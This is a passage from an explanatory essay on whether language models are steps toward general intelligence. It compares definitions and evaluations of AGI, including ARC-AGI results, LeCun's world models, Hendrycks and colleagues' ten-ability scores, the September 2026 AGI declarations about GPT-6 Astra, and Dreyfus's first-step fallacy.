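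Astra also works partly in the way Chollet recommended. He thought language models left out long searches through exact rules. When ARC Prize ran Astra, a language model, with a harness that could execute code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and models of each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened.

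### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has a different objection. He thinks predicting text can't teach a system enough about the physical world. In 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models.

One of LeCun's arguments compares quantities of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000), similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. LeCun replies that repetition makes the world predictable, which gives a system something to learn.

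His alternative is a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. One network turns video into a summary that leaves out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A second network predicts the summary of a missing or later part instead of every pixel. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the one whose result is closest to its goal.

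Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is an early example. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories outside its training data, picking up objects and placing them as shown in a picture. This is also zero-shot ability, with a picture instead of a written description, and it addresses a weakness of models trained on text. But the tasks were very simple, and V-JEPA 2's abilities are far narrower than a language model's.

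LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. That is a very large sum by academic standards, but about 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning per year by July.

### Testing for crowding out

That 1% is weak evidence that language models have slowed other approaches, because a smaller share of a much larger field can still be more people. If 300 of 1,000 researchers once worked on alternatives and 600 of 20,000 do now, the share has fallen from 30% to 3%, but the number of people has doubled. Crowding out in the stronger sense means that fewer people work on the alternatives, or that progress on them is slower, than if language models had never become popular. A study could look for this by following researchers who worked on program search or robotics before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and comparing how many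 changed subject after it with how many did in earlier years.

The ARC-AGI-1 contests are a small test of whether neglect mattered. The best score was about 20% in 2020 and had reached only about 35% by June 2024. That month, Chollet and Knoop announced more than $1 million in prizes, and by the end of the year the winning score was 53.5%. Progress sped up after people started paying attention, as we would expect if Chollet's argument were right. But the 35% score came from a small language model with test-time training, the approach that also won in 2024, so the extra attention went largely into finding a better way to use language models.

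Secrecy is easier to test because researchers can measure how long a private discovery takes to become public. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek published a working method four months later. That delay is far shorter than five years, but it may be unusually short because other laboratories knew from o1's release that such a method existed. A laboratory's failures, and the ideas it never turns into products, could stay hidden for much longer. Chollet said that large laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and not published the results.

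Language models help other approaches if they bring researchers tools, processors or money they would otherwise have lacked. Case and Danger's program uses no neural networks, but they used Claude models to help with the code and research. Combined with the 2025 contest winner's neural system, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. LeCun's investors might also have invested less if language models hadn't shown how much a successful AI company can earn. But demand from language-model companies also makes processors and skilled staff more expensive for everyone else.

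The most informative test would be to give a rival approach a budget closer to a language model's. If world models improved rapidly with AMI Labs' money and gained abilities that language models still lacked, that would suggest earlier researchers had been short of resources and make Chollet's charge more credible. If world models stalled even with that money, lack of funding would be a poor explanation for their slow progress.

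## Whether generalist language models count as steps toward general intelligence

Chollet has called language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford think these models had reached it by 2023. More test results have not settled the matter, because people mean different things by "general intelligence" and by progress toward it.

### The argument that AGI is already here

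Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument has three premises:

1. How general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions.
2. A system is general if it can take on tasks that its designers never planned for.
3. Language models can do this, and do it competently.

If all three are true, language models are general intelligences, though not yet very good ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

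The first premise is hard to dispute. A pocket calculator, Agüera y Arcas's example in Musser's article, is superhuman but narrow. The comparison with ENIAC is weaker. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so an old one differs from a new one mainly in speed and capacity. Language models have no such guarantee. When a 2023 model couldn't do a task, it usually gave a wrong answer, and more time didn't help much. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that a neural network can learn to approximate anything a computer can calculate. But even if some network could learn a task from the right examples, a particular trained model may not be able to do it.

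The third premise was doubtful in 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that leading models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and has a measurable result. Yet researchers later scored GPT-4 on ten mental abilities and gave it zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems. The premise is much easier to defend for models of late 2026, which can finish unfamiliar games and prove open conjectures.

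Some critics say that a real AGI must be built in a certain way, for example with explicit symbols and rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a good enough test should be sufficient, whatever is inside the system. That is reasonable, but their argument then depends on the quality of the tests. They accept that many tests are poor, because developers often tune a model to the exact types of question in an exam.

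The second premise, that generality alone is enough, also has the odd consequence that even the earliest large language models were AGI. Agüera y Arcas seems to accept this. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. The label would then cover models like GPT-2, whose summaries were barely better than random sentences, so calling a model AGI would tell us very little about what it could do.

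### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

In computer science, a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if solving it would make it possible to solve all the others in the class. In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. A maths problem, a legal dispute and a chess position can all be written as text followed by an answer, so a program that always predicted the right answer could handle all three.

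This argument has the same weakness as the one in the GPT-2 paper, because it describes a perfect predictor. Even a perfect predictor of web text would often reproduce people's mistakes, since the most likely continuation of a question isn't always the correct answer. Text also leaves out most physical skills. Developers have dealt with the first problem partly by rewarding correct answers, and with the second by adding images, video and recordings of robots. Agüera y Arcas's more modest point, that a model with language can call on other programs where it is weak, fits this history better. On this view, language is a good starting point for general intelligence but not enough by itself.

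Another objection comes from neurology. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do maths, play chess and compose music. Language and reasoning are therefore separate abilities in humans, and a system could have language without reasoning. Agüera y Arcas answers that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models.

The objection is a good reason not to infer reasoning from fluent writing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave a similar warning in 2023, describing the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after a film character whom people take seriously because of his appearance. But the objection doesn't show that a system trained on language can't reason, since a model may acquire the ability in a way that people don't. Tests in which good prose doesn't improve the score, such as games and formal proofs, are better evidence than facts about human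 brains.

### "Sparks" of AGI in GPT-4

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They argued that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete AGI. Standard benchmarks might have been in its training data, so they tested it mostly with unusual requests they had invented, such as a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

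In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in scientific papers. They made the request three times over a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to add it back, it put the horn in the right place.

Outside researchers could not repeat Bubeck and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, because OpenAI had not released the version tested or disclosed its training data. Bubeck and colleagues worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They acknowledged that their approach was informal and subjective, and that GPT-4 was poor at planning and did not learn from experience.

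A model is unlikely to be reproducing a stored answer when it responds to an unusual request, but its response, such as a rhyming proof, can still be a combination of familiar parts. Hand-picked successes also don't show how often a model fails. To measure that, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a definition of AGI to cover performance as well as generality. They rate each system as narrow or general, then give it a performance level by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a model's English writing only with that of people fluent in English.

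| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
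| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues made these ratings in September 2023, so current models aren't included. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level and OpenAI's charter definition at the Exceptional level. They think the Competent level best matches most other definitions.

A general system reaches a level if

number of tasks on which it meets the level's standard / number of tasks ≥ θ

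where θ is the share of tasks that counts as "most". Suppose that a model matches the median skilled adult on 850 of 1,000 cognitive tasks. It is a Competent AGI if θ is 80% but only an Emerging one if θ is 90%. Morris and colleagues leave θ open, saying only that it should probably be very high but below 100%. They don't provide a list of tasks either, because they think one research group shouldn't settle it alone.

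"Levels of AGI" says that the tasks used to measure general intelligence should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. It says some should test whether a system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help. Both remain weak points for agents. The paper also says the list of tasks should keep growing, because anyone can show that a system has not reached a given level of general intelligence by finding ordinary tasks that it fails.

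### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific standard, defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scoring system uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on more than a century of research into how people's results on different tests are related. The paper selects ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

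| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests are mostly simple. They include judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and, as a test of speed, drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and uneven results like these are why people call such models jagged.

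GPT-5's total score depends on how the ten abilities are weighted, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each and the other seven shared the remaining 85% equally, it would score 48.5%.

Adding up the points also hides serious weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

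It is also unclear how far a theory of human abilities applies to machines, because a good result on one test is weaker evidence of related abilities in a model than in a person. Morris and colleagues caution that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computer systems before using them. Likewise, a model that draws circles slowly with a mouse might still be excellent at accounting.

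In August 2026, GPT-5's 57% was still the newest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website. A current model would probably do better, especially on reasoning, but its score for long-term memory would depend on whether saved notes count as memory. A chatbot can use such notes to repeat last week's grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues call long prompts and document searches "capability contortions", which make up for a missing ability without supplying it. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so they would presumably count the notes. The best way to decide may be to test whether a system improves at a job over several weeks as much as a person would, regardless of where it stores its memories.

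### The declarations of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

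He hedged at the same briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft.

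Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Nvidia stood to benefit from the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors and that 400,000 more were coming. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents.

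According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but nobody can check his claim without a definition.

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* in 2026. The paper notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the later Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

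Astra's scores were uneven. It scored near-perfectly on FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced within days of the two declarations, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it.

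### Ten tasks chosen by a sceptic and an optimist

Marcus prefers a test that he devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet in December 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or professional can do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh
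- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

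The other three are to write a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay that could win an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of these tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The charge is partly fair, since a system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still need to produce prize-level work to reach eight, which almost no human could do. But Marcus also made the test easier by dropping physical tasks. An earlier list of his, which Morris and colleagues discuss, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

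Models have made the most progress on games and proofs. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though the benchmark's games are far smaller than commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task on the list. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is important enough to be a candidate for the discovery task, but a mathematician guided the approach. As of December 2026, nobody had shown that a model could do eight of the ten tasks.

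### One model, several verdicts

The table applies seven standards to GPT-6 Astra. The evidence is much the same throughout, but the verdict changes with the definition.

| Standard | What a system has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Take on tasks its designers did not plan for | Meets it |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | Match an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks | Almost certainly meets it |
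| Morris and colleagues, Competent | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Unclear without a list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Not scored, with long-term memory the main doubt |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Meets it on small games, not shown elsewhere |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of the ten tasks | Not shown |
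| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Does not meet it |

The last row is awkward for Brockman because OpenAI's own published definition is one of the hardest to satisfy. Much valuable work is manual, and Astra's scores on tests of office and computer work are well below 100%.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological tests or efficient learning did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others might disagree with individual verdicts.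 But the definitions measure different things, so they could lead to different verdicts on any model, including Astra, even if everyone had perfect information about it.

People who use the models every day also reach mixed verdicts. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, but the same model often wrongly answered the easy picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

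### Whether the term is too vague to use

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender would reject the question of whether language models are steps toward AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular technology. They say its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI in a leaked agreement as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think the promise of AGI helps companies attract investment and public money while avoiding regulation, and that it distracts people from existing social problems.

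They give strong evidence that the term is vague and that companies profit from the vagueness, but a vague term can still be useful. We can often say that one man is balder than another, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Similarly, in Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven. Its overall score is therefore at least as high however we weight the abilities, so we can call it the more general model without agreeing on what AGI is.

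The same reasoning doesn't settle whether a model has reached human level. A leading model knows more than any person but makes mistakes that few people would make, so the answer depends on how we weigh knowledge against reliability. Vagueness is therefore a much bigger problem for claims that AGI has arrived than for claims that models are becoming more general.

Hanna and Bender also doubt that a program that is good at one thing, such as predicting words, can do important work like autonomous science. Mathematical results from 2026 have weakened this part of their case. Their political argument doesn't depend on that doubt, since a company can use a vague promise to avoid scrutiny whether or not its product works.

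Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026) that the human level is still a natural place to draw a line. A system that can do fewer things than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce and could also do AI research. Todd thought no model had reached that point. He suggests using more precise terms where possible, such as "AI that can automate AI research" or "AI that can do most remote jobs".

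### The first-step fallacy

A model can fall short of every demanding definition of general intelligence and still be a step toward meeting one, but that claim needs its own evidence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, warned against treating early success as evidence that a project will reach its goal. He called this the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

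A higher score on a test of general intelligence doesn't show that the method behind it can produce general intelligence. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but it can't climb past the treetop.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument that it is a mistake to believe narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 first steps toward something more general. In her view, the recurring obstacle was machines' lack of common sense.

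Deep Blue fits this criticism very well, since its methods for searching chess moves were little help with anything else. GPT-3 fits it less well because it was already broad. It mostly lacked reliability and depth, and its successors have gained a lot of both while staying broad. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense, although their test covers only basic knowledge of how the world works, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

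But the warning still applies to any prediction that recent progress will continue until models can do everything. Models have improved most where a program can check the answer. If the same methods work poorly for open-ended jobs, even very large gains in mathematics might not lead to general intelligence.

### Telling a step from a dead end

Dreyfus's argument shows only that early success isn't enough to establish progress toward general intelligence. Some early methods do become part of the final system. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, but later aircraft kept their method of controlling a plane about three axes. Three kinds of evidence would help to show whether the methods behind language models are likely to become part of a generally intelligent system.

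Today's leading language models build on GPT-2 in a way that a rocket does not build on tree climbing. Pretraining on text, the method behind GPT-2, is still the first stage in making them, and developers have added instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and tools. GPT-2 was clearly a step toward GPT-6 Astra, whether or not Astra is a step toward AGI.

A critic who predicts what a method can't do provides a fair test of it. Chollet said in 2024 that language models could not deal with novelty, and reasoning models have since made large gains on his tests. These gains are good evidence that novelty was not a fixed limit, at least in small games. They are weaker evidence for text prediction alone, because they came after developers added other kinds of training.

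Average scores can keep rising while an essential ability stays at zero. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at 0. Since then, notes and files have helped agents retain information, but agents still learn less from practice than they could.

Long-term learning could therefore help answer the question. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving a model a small module that keeps adjusting its weights as it gains experience. If an agent built this way improved as much as a new employee over three months in an office, that would be strong evidence that language models are a step toward general intelligence. If developers achieved this only by starting again with a different kind of system, perhaps one of LeCun's world models, language models would look more like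 a dead end.

Even then, language models could have made AGI arrive sooner, because they can write code and run experiments for a system that works quite differently from themselves.
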